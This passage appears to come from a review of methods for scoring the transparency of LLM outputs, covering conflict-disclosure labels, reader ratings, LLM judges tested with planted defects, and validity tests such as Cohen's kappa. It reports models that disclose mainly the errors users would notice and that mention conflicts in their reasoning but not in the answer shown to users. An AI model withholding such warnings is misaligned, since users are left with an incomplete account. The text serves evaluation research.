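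| Reader agency preservation | The model complies and gives the reader enough information to check or dispute the central claim |

These labels can reveal a problem that citation checks miss. If a model wrote the wrong treatment into the protocol and cited the supplied article, the citation would pass the attribution test because the article recommends that treatment, but the protocol would still get a "no" for conflict detection.

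In a simpler multiple-choice test, which also included two older sets of questions, the models chose an answer and justified it in two to four sentences. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses pointed it out. When a response did so, the model was much more likely to keep the correct answer.

Gemini and the two open models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, while Claude mentioned it more often in its justifications. When a model mentioned the conflict only in its reasoning, a user who saw only the justification would have missed the warning. For the commercial models, the reasoning text was presumably a summary, so a conflict missing from it may have been present in the original reasoning.

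For the realistic requests, the five models also rated how plausible each article was. Almost all responses pointed out the conflict when the article was least plausible, but only about 25% did so when it was most plausible. Luo and colleagues conclude that models mostly disclose the errors that users are most likely to notice. But the plausibility ratings came from the models, not from experts or users, and a model that accepted an article's claims may not have detected any conflict to disclose. A "no" for conflict detection therefore covers both models that missed the error and models that detected it but did not report it.

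Adding up the six labels would not score transparency fairly. GPT-5.4 tended to comply and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. A model that complies can get up to five "yes" labels, but one that refuses can get at most two, even if it explains exactly why the protocol would be dangerous. Refusal and compliance are also hard to separate. In a manual review of 74 refusals, the researchers found some in which the model had corrected the key claim and drafted a revised text, which another judge might have counted as compliance. They do not report comparing the judge's labels with human labels.

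### What reader ratings measure

Evaluators can also ask readers whether an output seems well sourced. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications*, did this for EZCollegeApp, which suggests answers to questions on application forms and cites the student's own documents. In a pilot study, five students and five counsellors rated answers from 50 completed forms, giving 90% of the answers 4 or 5 out of 5 for being well grounded.

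This does not show that the evaluators caught errors. They were asked whether an answer *appeared* to be based on facts from the student's profile, which a rater can judge without opening a citation. Suppose two raters see the same 50 answers, five of them wrong. One checks every citation, finds all five errors and marks those answers down. The other checks nothing and marks down five correct answers because they are awkwardly worded. Both approve 90% of the answers. To tell these raters apart, the researchers would have to know which answers were wrong and whether those answers got the low ratings.

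The paper's automated check of citations has a similar weakness. It counted a citation as relevant if the cited text was similar enough to the answer (a cosine similarity above 0.7), and 92% of the citations passed. But "a grade average of 3.9" is very similar to "a grade average of 3.6", so the check could pass an answer that would lead a student to misstate their record.

Clarity ratings are still useful for finding confusing designs, since readers are unlikely to use a trace they can't understand. But readers can rate a design as clear and also have a high rate of false trust, meaning that many of the answers they accept are wrong.

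### Whether LLM judges notice defects

Scoring long reports by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly use LLM judges. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on the work of research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report with sources. They took the record of an agent's work, or its final report, and had an LLM add one defect in one place. For example, the LLM might cite a source that does not support a claim, or change a date in a search. Two people then checked that the edited version contained the defect and the original did not.

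A judge scored the two versions separately and was right only if it gave the original the higher score.

| Part of the agent's work | Pairs | Best judge | Original scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These results are poor, but they do not show that the judges were guessing, because ties counted as mistakes. A judge that gave every version the same score would have got 0%. If a judge tied on 50 of 100 pairs, preferred the original in 40 and preferred the defective version in 10, its accuracy would be 40%, although it was right in 80% of the pairs where its scores differed. The accuracy figures do not show how many mistakes were ties, but in either case a reader could not rely on the score to fall when a report contains a bad citation.

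Some defects were much easier to notice than others. GPT-5.4 gave the lower score to 10 of the 11 records in which the agent had used the wrong tool, but to only 20 of the 54 records in which a cited source did not support a claim or a claim had no basis in any source. Unsupported claims of these two kinds are the defects that matter most for traceable evidence.

The judges were more accurate when they saw a single step or passage than when they saw the whole record or report. GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on reports rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. But the researchers knew where the defect was and showed the judge that part. In ordinary use, a judge would have to check every part of a report and might mark down many sound ones. The judges did better with the whole text for some defects, such as a report that drifts off topic.

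Accuracy fell further when the original had to outscore every one of four to seven defective versions. This matters to developers who generate several reports and use a judge to pick the best one. The defects were artificial and later models may be better judges, so these percentages may not apply to current systems.

### Four tests for a transparency score

Before relying on a transparency score, a reader would want to know how it does on four tests.

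**Do raters agree?** Two people who score the same output separately should give it similar scores. Simple agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 outputs discloses a conflict. They agree on 90, and each answers "no" 90 times. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the outputs by chance alone. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, well below the raw agreement of 0.90.

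If an LLM assigns the scores, they should be close to the scores that people give. This comparison is only meaningful if people agree with one another. In Peerify's benchmark, two sets of reference labels agreed barely more often than chance, so no judge could have matched both. Agreement among several LLM judges is not a substitute for agreement with people because, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge, averaging the judges' scores does not remove biases they share.

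One way to test a transparency score is to plant a defect in the output and check whether the score drops. If an evaluator replaces a memo's link to a council notice with a link to a page about ticket refunds, the memo's score for traceable evidence should fall. It should stay the same if she changes only the font or the order of the statements.

To test whether higher transparency scores predict better error detection, researchers could give two groups of readers the same memo containing errors, one group with a high-scoring trace and the other with a low-scoring trace. If higher scores do predict better detection, the group with the high-scoring trace should catch more of the errors without rejecting more of the correct statements.

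None of the papers above reports that its instrument fully passed any of these tests.

| Instrument | Raters agree | Judge matches people | Score drops with planted defects | Predicts error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Markets score (Ahuja) | Not tested with people; moderate agreement between LLM judges | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Epistemic transparency labels (Luo and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Partly passed | Not tested |
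| LLM-FACETS (Lucas and colleagues) | Not tested with people | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |
| EZCollegeApp ratings (Liu, You and colleagues) | Not reported | Does not apply, since people gave the ratings | Not reported | Not tested |
| General LLM judges (Wang, He and colleagues) | People agreed about the defects, not about scores | Not tested on scores | Mostly failed | Not tested |

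Some of the reported figures are weaker evidence for these scoring methods than they may appear. Lucas and colleagues ran their LLM-based measures five times, and the scores varied little (a standard deviation below 0.05). This shows that the LLM judge is consistent, but not that it is accurate. Wang, He and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between two annotators who judged whether a defect was present. That is good evidence that the planted defects were real, but not that people would agree on how transparent a report is.

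The epistemic transparency labels come closest to passing the test with planted defects. When the document was correct, the judge found far fewer responses that pointed out a conflict, so it was not answering "yes" every time. But this comparison changed the models' answers as well as the document. A more direct test would be to delete the disclosure from an answer that discloses a conflict and see whether the label changes to "no".

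Studies that evaluate citations, such as the audits of Google's AI Overviews, have done more to compare their automated judges with human raters than studies that score whole outputs. But those comparisons cover only whether a source supports a claim, which is easier to define than the transparency of a whole output.

Researchers could use material from existing experiments for the test of error detection. In Irons and colleagues' study, for example, people caught about twice as many wrong answers when shown passages from the article as when shown an LLM's explanation. Evaluators who did not know these results could score both kinds of material for transparency. If the explanations scored higher, perhaps because they were clearer and more complete, the scoring method would fail the test. The comparison should also include the correct answers that people rejected, since people shown passages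 rejected more of those too.
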